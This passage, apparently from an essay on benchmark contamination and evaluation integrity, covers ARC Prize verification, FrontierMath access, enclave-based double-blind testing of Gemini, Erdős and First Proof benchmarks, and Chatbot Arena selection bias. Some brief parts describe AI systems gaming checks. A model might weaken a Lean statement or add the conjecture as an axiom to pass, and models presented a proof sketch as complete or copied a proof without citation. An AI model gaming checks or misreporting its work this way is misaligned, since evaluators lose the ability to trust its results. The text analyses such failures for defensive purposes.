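Researchers outside the big companies can submit their own systems, and ARC Prize picks a few to verify. The complete source code has to be public. Staff read it to check that it doesn't record the tasks or send them to an unknown service. They then swap in the semi-private tasks and run the program, which has to finish within 12 hours. This audit can catch a dishonest submitter, but many submissions send the tasks to commercial models, which the audit can't cover, so the developers of those models receive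 the tasks too.

ARC Prize accepts a submission's score only if its public and semi-private results roughly agree. The permitted difference depends on the version:

| Version | Easier set | Largest permitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Public | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | About equal | 3 points |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Semi-private | 15 points |

A system that scores 80% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on the semi-private ones would fail, which is the right result if someone had tuned it to the public tasks, but a system that had memorised both sets would pass. The rule also applies the same limit whichever score is higher. Suppose systems tuned to neither set usually score 10 points higher on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 than on the public ones. A developer could then inflate a system's public score by 25 points, putting it 15 points above the semi-private score, and the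 system would still pass.

The margin on ARC-AGI-2 is so narrow that a system could fail by chance, without any cheating. If each set had 120 tasks and a system could solve half the tasks in each, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.5 points, and the two scores would differ by more than 3 points nearly two-thirds of the time. For a system that solves only 5% of the tasks, the gap would still exceed 3 points more than a quarter of the time. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further, but by itself it is only weak evidence of cheating.

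ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores over time, and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. That makes sense when the public tasks are easier, because a leak would raise the semi-private score toward the public one. On ARC-AGI-3, where the semi-private score is normally higher, a leak would widen the gap. The gap also shrinks without a leak when a system's scores approach 100%, as GPT-6 Astra's have in its adapted harness.

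If ARC Prize suspects a violation, it investigates, and its board recommends a penalty after consulting the academics. The foundation can remove the results, publicly announce the removal and ban the offender, permanently if necessary. Of these penalties, the public announcement would probably hurt a large company most. But ARC Prize would first need evidence. The organisers of the ImageNet competition could count Baidu's submissions because they went to the competition's own server. ARC Prize has no comparable record of what developers do with the tasks they receive.

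### Who owned FrontierMath

An evaluator can also give the developer the questions but withhold the answers, as the ImageNet competition did with its test images. A developer could still cheat by working out the answers itself and training on them. This is easy for photographs, since anyone can label a dog. For research-level mathematics, the developer would have to hire experts, or run a strong model many times and trust its most common answer. Withholding the answers therefore protects hard tests better than easy ones, and the protection weakens as models improve.

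Epoch AI planned to use this arrangement for part of FrontierMath after a dispute over who could see the problems. When it announced the benchmark in November 2024, many people understood that the problems were secret from all AI companies. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its model o3, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, and a new version of Epoch's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch explained the terms only later, in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

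- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set.
- The holdout set would have 50 problems. OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
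- Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally, as an Epoch employee acknowledged in an online discussion.

The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to email the problems or put them in online editors. Many didn't know that an AI company would receive the problems. The contract stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and it told only some. Epoch admitted it should have communicated better, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

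Some critics objected mainly to the secrecy. They argued that people had contributed because they wanted to warn the world about powerful AI, but had unknowingly given an AI company a tool for improving its models. This complaint is about consent, so it would apply even if every published score were accurate.

Several people urged Epoch to get written confirmation of OpenAI's promise not to train on the test data. One contributor replied that this would hardly reassure him, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and companies often train on test data without noticing. A written promise would still have some value, since breaking it would carry a greater legal risk if a whistleblower came forward.

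A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't rule out overfitting by reuse, which is the more likely risk. OpenAI could score every unfinished version of a model on FrontierMath, and no other company had the solutions needed to do the same. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, a comparison between its models and a competitor's could favour OpenAI.

Epoch argued in its defence that AI companies benefit from uncontaminated tests. Its lead mathematician said he personally believed o3's score and thought OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for the result until it had tested the model on the holdout problems. He said the holdout set was still being developed, although a colleague had just written about it as though it already existed.

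A holdout of 50 problems can expose only a large advantage. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's early access could therefore have added several points to a score undetected.

### Sending the system to the evaluator

Hidden tasks are much safer when developers submit their systems to the evaluator than when the evaluator sends out the tasks. NIST has announced a programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data, inside an environment that NIST keeps isolated. The first three tasks involve image analysis.

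When a developer submits its model for the evaluator to run, the evaluator could copy the model. A dishonest developer could also hide instructions in the submitted program that save the tasks or send them out. The evaluator can prevent most of this by disconnecting the machine from the internet, and can check the machine's records for attempted connections. The public has to trust the evaluator to run the test properly and report the true score.

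If the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other, they can give both the model and the tasks to a neutral third party. Bucknall and colleagues expect political difficulties, since developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation and everyone would have to agree that the third party was unbiased. The third party would also need very good security, because stolen weights can't be recalled, whereas leaked questions can be replaced with new ones.

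### Computing on data that nobody can read

The model and the test set could both stay secret if a machine could run the test without revealing either to the people who operate it. Rajore and colleagues, at Microsoft Research India, built TRUCE in 2024 to make this practical. The platform supports five arrangements, three of which require the participants to trust the developer, the benchmark's owner or a third party. The fourth uses a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment whose contents the machine's operator can't read. The fifth uses secure multi-party computation, in which the developer and the evaluator each keep their data on their own machine, and the two machines exchange encrypted messages to compute the result.

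Rajore and colleagues measured how long each method took with Llama 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a language test of 5,153 items. The total times below are their time per item multiplied by the number of items.

| Method | Time per item | Time for the whole test | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's ordinary machine | 0.053 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | 4.6 minutes | 26 GB |
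| Multi-party computation | 12.3 seconds | 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The enclave slowed Llama by only about 1%. It slowed BERT, a much smaller model, by 18%, but BERT takes only about a thousandth of a second per item. Multi-party computation was about 230 times slower than the ordinary machine. With multi-party computation, nobody has to trust a chip maker, but both sides must know the model's architecture, which developers like to keep secret, and the fastest versions assume that everyone follows the procedure honestly. For models much larger than Llama 2 7B, enclaves are the more realistic choice.

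An enclave relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. The chip uses them to do two things.

The system encrypts everything in the enclave's working memory. It creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. An employee of the cloud company who examined the memory would find only encrypted data.

The chip also proves which software is running, through a process called attestation. As each layer of software loads, from the firmware to the application, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs a report listing the hashes, and the manufacturer's certificate confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip. Before sending any data, the user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. The user also supplies a random number that must appear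 in the report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

A matching hash proves that the enclave is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. To check that it is safe, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. If nobody can do this, users know only that the software hasn't changed.

These guarantees protect a customer from the cloud company. A double-blind test also has to protect the developer and the evaluator from each other. That would be simple if both could read all the code and check that it released only the score. But a developer's code for running its model contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method.

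Trask, Messing and colleagues propose that each side black out the secret parts of its code. Software in the enclave then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as the basic arithmetic functions in an open-source machine learning library. If none of those functions can send data out, the hidden code can't either, whatever it computes.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

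*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 rehearsal by the nonprofit OpenMined, with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's tasks. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

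In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and confidential tasks. AVERI, an American institute for AI evaluation, tested the model on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both tests were about safety more than capability, but a capability test would need the same protection.

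Trask, Messing and colleagues describe the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator prepares its prompts and its own code.
2. One of them rents and starts an enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers. The AILuminate test used a machine in Google's cloud with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip.
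3. Both ask the enclave for a signed report of its software and check it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the prompts to practise with.
5. Both upload their code and their secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with the secret parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they agreed on.

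After the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff judged them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses. PySyft is OpenMined's software for managing the exchange.

The technical report gives no scores or costs. It is good evidence that a large developer and outside evaluators can agree to such a test and carry it out, but it gives no evidence of how safely Gemini behaved. Most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined, which supplied the technology, although some are from AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute.

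### What the evaluators still had to trust

Attestation depends on secrets in the chip and on the manufacturer's signing keys, and if either leaked, an attacker could forge a report. The chip's lowest layers of software are also closed, so outsiders can't inspect or rebuild them. Trask, Messing and colleagues argue that these layers are hard to use against one particular evaluator because every customer gets the same version. But researchers have broken into earlier enclaves, for instance by inferring secrets from the timing of operations.

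The cloud operator is a bigger concern, because in this pilot it was Google, which was also the developer under test. That weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to read the data and neither has much reason to. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators had to rely on Google for part of the proof that Google couldn't see the prompts. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would greatly reduce this problem. The 2024 rehearsal ran on Microsoft's cloud, with attestation services from Microsoft and NVIDIA.

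The same technology gives a stronger guarantee when Google has no stake in the result. IT Brief New Zealand describes a system for testing medical AI on patient records in Google's enclaves, where hospitals can keep their data, and developers their code, private from each other. Google has little reason to look at the model or the records if it owns neither.

The evaluators of Gemini also had to trust code they couldn't read. The team decided that rewriting the software that runs the model to use only open-source components would take too much engineering work, so some of Google's code ran in the enclave without being inspected or restricted to approved functions. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't rebuild it and get an identical hash because the build process uses private signing keys.

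Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report supports a weaker claim. Google could not have read the prompts by accident, as it could with an ordinary API through a forgotten log or a careless engineer. It might have been able to read them by hiding instructions in its uninspected code or by tampering with the attestation service. Nothing suggests that it did, and either method would have required people to commit deliberate fraud and risk exposure. For a benchmark owner worried mainly about accidental training on the test, the pilot was a real improvement on zero data retention.

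Attestation also didn't show that the tested model was the one Google sells. It can identify the software in the enclave, and could in principle identify the weights too, but customers get their answers from other machines. An evaluator could send the same harmless questions to both models and compare the answers, which would expose a crude substitution but might miss a subtle one. Bucknall and colleagues hope that developers will eventually be able to prove cryptographically that the tested and deployed versions match.

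Larger models will be harder to test this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many, and the timing of messages between the chips could reveal how a model works. Trask, Messing and colleagues put the slowdown in computing at under 5%. They see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles, as they were in the 2024 rehearsal.

A developer that can't see the test also can't help fix it. When METR, under an earlier name, audited one of Anthropic's models, Anthropic read the final report and concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their methods. OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3 to the harness because it could run the public games itself. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they then waste time rediscovering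 what the developer already knows. In a double-blind test, the developer can also use the dummy prompts to check that the model receives its instructions correctly and that nothing cuts off its answers.

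## Tests whose answers nobody knows yet

These controls protect existing answers. An evaluator can do without them by setting tasks that had no answer when the developer trained the model, because nobody had solved the problem or the material is newer than the model. The questions can be public, since the model had no answers to memorise. Marking becomes the hard part, because the evaluator has no answer key either.

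### Sixty-eight open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on erdosproblems.com. For a benchmark with Epoch AI, Bloom reviewed 652 open problems and chose those he thought most difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a human solution to any chosen problem had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, all open as of August 2026.

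One of them, from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers, none larger than *N*, in which no two subsets have the same sum. {1, 2, 4, 8} is such a set, and so is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that *N* is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. To score a point, a system must prove or disprove the conjecture.

Epoch gives each system one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The system works without human help or internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. At the launch in September, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none. Astra has solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so it does far better on hard problems that mathematicians have solved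 than on ones they haven't.

A lead of two problems to zero is small. If Astra and Sol were equally good and there were exactly two problems that only one of them solved, Astra would be the one to solve both a quarter of the time. But Epoch also ran Astra on the same problems many more times, with larger budgets and other settings, and it solved those two every time. The other models had only one try at each problem.

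| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, on sets with distinct subset sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74, on infinite graphs | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126, on prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548, on trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571, on graphs that avoid a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

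One of the solutions to the 1931 problem came from the official run, but Epoch didn't count it because it turned out to have cost more than $300. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch had used Sol's, which were about half as high.

Counting failed attempts, Astra's cost per famous open problem solved is much higher than the few hundred dollars one might infer from the last column alone. Epoch also made 172 repeated attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, and all of them failed. Across all attempts it spent more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per conjecture solved. In the official run, the cost per conjecture solved was about $10,000.

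By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists every solution and whether it came from an official run, another Epoch attempt or someone else. The list matters because later models may train on these solutions. For the models Epoch had tested by then, all published training cutoffs (the dates when their training data ends) were in June 2026 or earlier, before the first solution.

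When testing a newer model, Epoch can drop the conjectures solved before that model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This excludes problems whose solutions the newer model may have seen in training, but it also removes the problems that earlier systems solved. On the 51 conjectures still open in late October, Astra's launch score would be zero.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

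Anyone can check that {3, 5, 6, 7} has no two subsets with the same sum by adding up all 16 subsets. The result of the check doesn't depend on who found the set or how. With Lean, a programming language for mathematics, anyone can check long and general proofs in the same way. The author writes out the definitions, the statement and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic and a few axioms.

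A reader therefore needs only the proof file and a computer with Lean to check the result, whereas checking an ordinary benchmark score requires rerunning the model or trusting whoever ran it. A biased evaluator or an unusual harness can't make a false theorem pass the Lean check.

A model can still try to cheat the checker, for instance by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or by adding the conjecture as an axiom. Epoch uses a program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, to catch this. Comparator works as follows:

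1. It compiles Epoch's own copy of the conjecture and the model's submission separately, in an isolated environment.
2. It checks that the submission proves the identical statement, and that every definition behind the statement is unchanged.
3. It rejects any axiom beyond Lean's standard three.
4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the beginning.

The Lean statement may still not mean what the mathematician meant. Bloom chose or reviewed the statements himself, but other projects have had trouble with this. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the nine were formal statements belonging to seven problems, and only four of those problems were unambiguously solved. One of the others concerns the "density"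 of a set, which can mean three things. The agent disproved the conjecture for one meaning and proved it for another, and the third is still open.

Requiring Lean can also make a system look weaker than it is. A model may have a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating it, especially if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet written in Lean.

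### What the proof leaves out

A proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how often an AI system succeeds, what that costs or how much people help. In his lecture *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao frames the question of AI's ability in mathematics around these three measures and the quality of the work. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his complaint about the evidence so far: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

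OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents "a selection of ten results" on long-standing open problems. The number of problems tried matters, because a mathematician with one particular problem would find a model that solved ten out of twenty far more useful than one that solved ten out of ten thousand.

OpenAI's October release gave a better idea of its model's success rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the company had given the model. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried. An earlier announcement had given a rate of 45%. Readers can't use either rate to estimate the model's chance of solving the next problem without knowing how the problems were chosen.

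Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It had published its prompts for only ten, so readers couldn't see how much guidance the model had received for the rest. Epoch avoids this uncertainty by running the systems itself and publishing the harness.

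### The problems that GPT-5 looked up

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this a misrepresentation because GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. On Bloom's website, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

Finding papers that mathematicians had overlooked for years is useful. But it is evidence that a model can search the literature, and Weil had claimed that it could solve open problems. A Lean proof wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

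"Nobody knows the answer" therefore usually means that nobody who looked has found one. It is safer to assume that a famous problem is unsolved, since more people have looked for a solution. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure, and that the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. Most of the 68 problems have received a great deal of attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely.

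Even a new solution may draw heavily on old work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range from copying a published proof to combining known methods in a new way, which is also how people do much of their research. Experts may need a long time to place a particular proof on that range.

### First Proof

The First Proof project uses problems that somebody has solved but not published. This guarantees that each problem has a solution and gives the organisers some idea of its difficulty. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) released ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers. They published the answers on 13 February, after giving everyone about a week to try the questions.

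Two of the questions were less new than the organisers had intended. Martin Hairer had posted on his homepage a very short sketch of the proof for his question, and GPT-5.2 Pro cited it as though it were a complete proof. On Tamara Kolda's question, a model gave a better solution than her own. She then searched for the solution's main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the model hadn't cited.

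The first round had no rules about human help and no official marking. OpenAI published its attempts, and The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* (2026) reports that the company believed at least five had succeeded. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and sometimes couldn't tell how much of the work mathematicians had done.

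*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, in which the organisers ran the systems themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to answer, without further input. Two or three experts judged each solution without knowing which system had written it, and chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass.

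A proof could pass even if a referee found a gap in it, as long as a specialist could repair the gap so obviously that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct proof would also pass despite bad citations. Three systems passed on a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. One of them followed his paper line by line in places and kept his labels, but never cited it. The organisers wrote that journal reviewers would have flagged this as plagiarism if a person had submitted it.

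Schwartz had expected that a system might adapt his proof, and had phrased the problem so that nobody could simply quote his theorem. The pass is therefore good evidence that the systems could adapt an argument to a new setting, which he thought a good graduate student could do fairly quickly. Finding the argument had taken him about four years, and the pass is poor evidence that the systems could have found it themselves.

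| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the systems | Participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Marking | Informal discussion | Four verdicts | Scores from −1 to 1 |
| Best system | No official score | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| OpenAI's model without an outside harness | No official score | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

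In October, the organisers began deducting marks for wrong solutions, while a blank answer scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, solved three problems and left five blank. The rule rewards a system for recognising when it has failed, which matters to anyone who would otherwise spend days checking a wrong proof.

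The best system in both rounds was ProofCouncil, an academic harness that makes many calls to OpenAI's models and a few from other companies. In October it cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone, so its two extra solutions cost more than $900 each. First Proof found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

The rise from five problems solved in June to seven in October is weak evidence of progress by itself. With ten problems per round, the difference is about one standard error, and the problems, models and marking scheme all changed. The June problems were also ones that several weaker models had failed to solve in half-hour trials, so the scores don't measure the success rate on research problems in general. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) addresses this kind of selection by testing models on randomly drawn conjectures.

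Once First Proof has published the answers, a developer who runs a new system on the same problems has to find new referees or accept weaker marking. The team behind a harness called Ansatz, for instance, used a language model to compare its results on the October problems with the published answers, a comparison that didn't check the proofs.

### Text newer than the model

Evaluators can also test models on ordinary material published after the models were trained. LiveCodeBench, for example, uses recent programming problems. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts new text, which requires no questions or answer key. In July 2026, Tan and colleagues collected 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code, and tested 80 models on them.

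A model reads each text one token at a time and gives a probability for whatever comes next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, that token costs 1 bit. If it gave a probability of 1/1,024, the token costs 10 bits. The total is the length to which an ideal compression program could shrink the text using the model's predictions. For a text of *n* bytes, the compression rate is

100 × (−Σ log₂ *p*ₜ) / 8*n*,

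where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to token *t*. Lower is better. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best overall rate, 6.0%, which means that 1,000 bytes of text would shrink to about 60.

Such a score supports a claim about predicting text, but most capability claims are about doing tasks. Tan and colleagues found that models with better compression rates on technical text also tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Much of this correlation may reflect model size, since the number of parameters accounts for 91.5% of the variation in compression rates. The method also needs the model's probabilities and works only for base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions. Most people use commercial products that have had that training.

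New text can contain old content. A program published in July 2026 may include functions that its author copied from a ten-year-old project, and a news article may repeat paragraphs from earlier reports. Gemma's rate was 3.2% on C++ code and 9.2% on English fiction. Code is more regular than fiction and programmers also copy more, but the rates don't show how much each contributes to the difference. Tan and colleagues remove near-duplicates from their samples, but acknowledge that models may still have seen copies elsewhere and that published training cutoffs may be incomplete.

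Tan and colleagues also have to keep collecting new texts, since a model trained in 2027 can learn the July 2026 samples like any other public text. To compare that model with an older one, they would have to run both on the new collection, because one month's news may be easier to predict than another's.

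## Preregistration: fixing the test plan in advance

Fresh tasks stop a model from remembering the answers, but they don't stop the people running a test from trying it several ways and publishing the best result. Premise 5, that nobody picked the result from among many, needs separate protection. In medicine and psychology, researchers preregister studies by writing down their hypothesis, method and analysis before seeing any results, and depositing the document somewhere that dates it. Readers can then compare the plan with the published study. In *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed preregistration for research on language software and noted that the field rarely discussed it.

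### The choices in an ordinary test

Whoever runs a capability test has to settle at least eight things:

1. Which version of the model to test, and at what reasoning setting.
2. How to word the prompt.
3. Which harness to use.
4. How many tokens and how much time to allow.
5. How many runs to make, and whether to report their average or the best.
6. Which runs to exclude, for instance because a server crashed or the model cheated.
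7. How to score the answers.
8. Which benchmarks to report.

With only two reasonable options for each, there are 2^8 = 256 ways to run the test, and the reader usually sees one.

The choice of scoring rule alone can make a modest result look impressive. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how widely people will share a social media post. A model can be right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten reposts, because very few posts do. But when the task is to predict the number of reposts, a model using the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

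Developers also tend to report scores from a favourable prompt. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can compare meanings. It compared the scores developers had reported with the scores the same models got across a range of plausible prompts. Most models' reported scores were above the median of that range. A developer can cause this without meaning to mislead, by reporting the prompt that worked best during development.

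Adding tasks to the test doesn't solve this. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the variation due to prompts and judge models stays the same however many tasks there are. If rewording the prompt typically moves the score by *s*, the standard error for one arbitrary prompt is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *s*²).

With a score of 80% and *s* = 3 points, this is 3.5 points on 500 tasks and still 3.0 points on 50,000.

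Honest decisions can also bias a score if they depend on the results. Suppose an evaluator gets a disappointing score, looks for a problem and finds that the harness cut off a few long answers. She fixes it and reruns the test. She wouldn't have looked if the first score had been good. Assume the fix makes no difference, and she reruns the test whenever the first score is below the model's true level. Half the time she keeps the first score, which is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. The other half she reports a new score, which is right on average. Her published scores are therefore about 0.4 standard errors too high on average, or 2.4 percentage points on a test of 43 tasks where the model's true success rate is 80%.

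### The best of N

Deliberate selection has a larger effect. Suppose a developer tests *N* versions of a system that all have the same true success rate *p*, and publishes the highest score. If each score has a standard error of σ, the published one will on average be

*p* + *m*_N σ,

where *m*_N is the expected largest value among *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A good approximation is

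*m*_N ≈ Φ⁻¹((*N* − 0.375) / (*N* + 0.25)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For *N* = 27, the fraction is 0.977 and *m*_N is 2.0.

| Versions tested | Expected excess in standard errors | Excess on 500 tasks, with a true rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 point |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.5 points |

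On a test of only 43 tasks, the best of 27 equally capable versions would score about 12 points too high. Most of the excess comes from the first few versions, so a limit on submissions has to be very strict to remove it.

The real effect is smaller than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, versions of one system mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks. If their scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Second, versions differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the true rates have a standard deviation of τ, the best score exceeds the versions' average by *m*_N √(σ² + τ²), but only a share σ² / (σ² + τ²) of that is luck. When τ equals σ, half of the lead is real.

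### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The Arena turns these votes into ratings using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. An AI model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and one with a 17-point lead should win about 52%.

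In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about two million contests on Chatbot Arena, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected some 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to identify models running under aliases. They found 27 unreleased versions from Meta in the weeks before it launched Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found 16 more from Meta in a separate ranking for models that handle images, and none from academic laboratories. Providers could test several versions, release one and leave the other scores unpublished.

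To measure how much a provider can gain by choosing which result to publish, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. The 95% intervals extend about 21 points each way, so the difference is only about 1.1 standard errors, which is within ordinary chance. A provider that can publish the higher-rated copy still benefits from that difference. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, so the higher-rated version probably was better.

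The paper's simulations don't give a reliable estimate of the gain. Its summary gives an increase of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. By the formula above, the ratings would need a standard deviation of 65 points to produce the first figure and 27 to produce the second, so the two figures can't describe the same situation.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, objected that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. That estimate is plausible. Between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating based on *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n*, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The best of 50 equal versions would then gain about 14 points, and the best of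 27 about 13.

LMArena added that the bias disappears as new users vote on the released model. How fast it disappears depends on whether the old votes still count. If the Arena pools 3,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 fresh ones, an 11-point bias falls only to nearly 7 points. If it counted only the fresh votes, the bias would be gone at once. LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

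The company also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that it had published its policy on private tests in March 2024, that any provider could use them, and that it had helped Cohere, where many of the researchers work, to test nine models in early 2025. In an earlier reply it had stressed that it publishes scores only for models that providers release. The programmer Simon Willison found that reply disappointing because it didn't address the choice of which model to release.

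Private testing also produces data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

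If a provider chose its model from dozens of candidates using Arena votes, a lead of a few points from those same votes is weak evidence that the model is better. Luck in that selection can't explain a lead of 50 points.

### Thirteen hours or six

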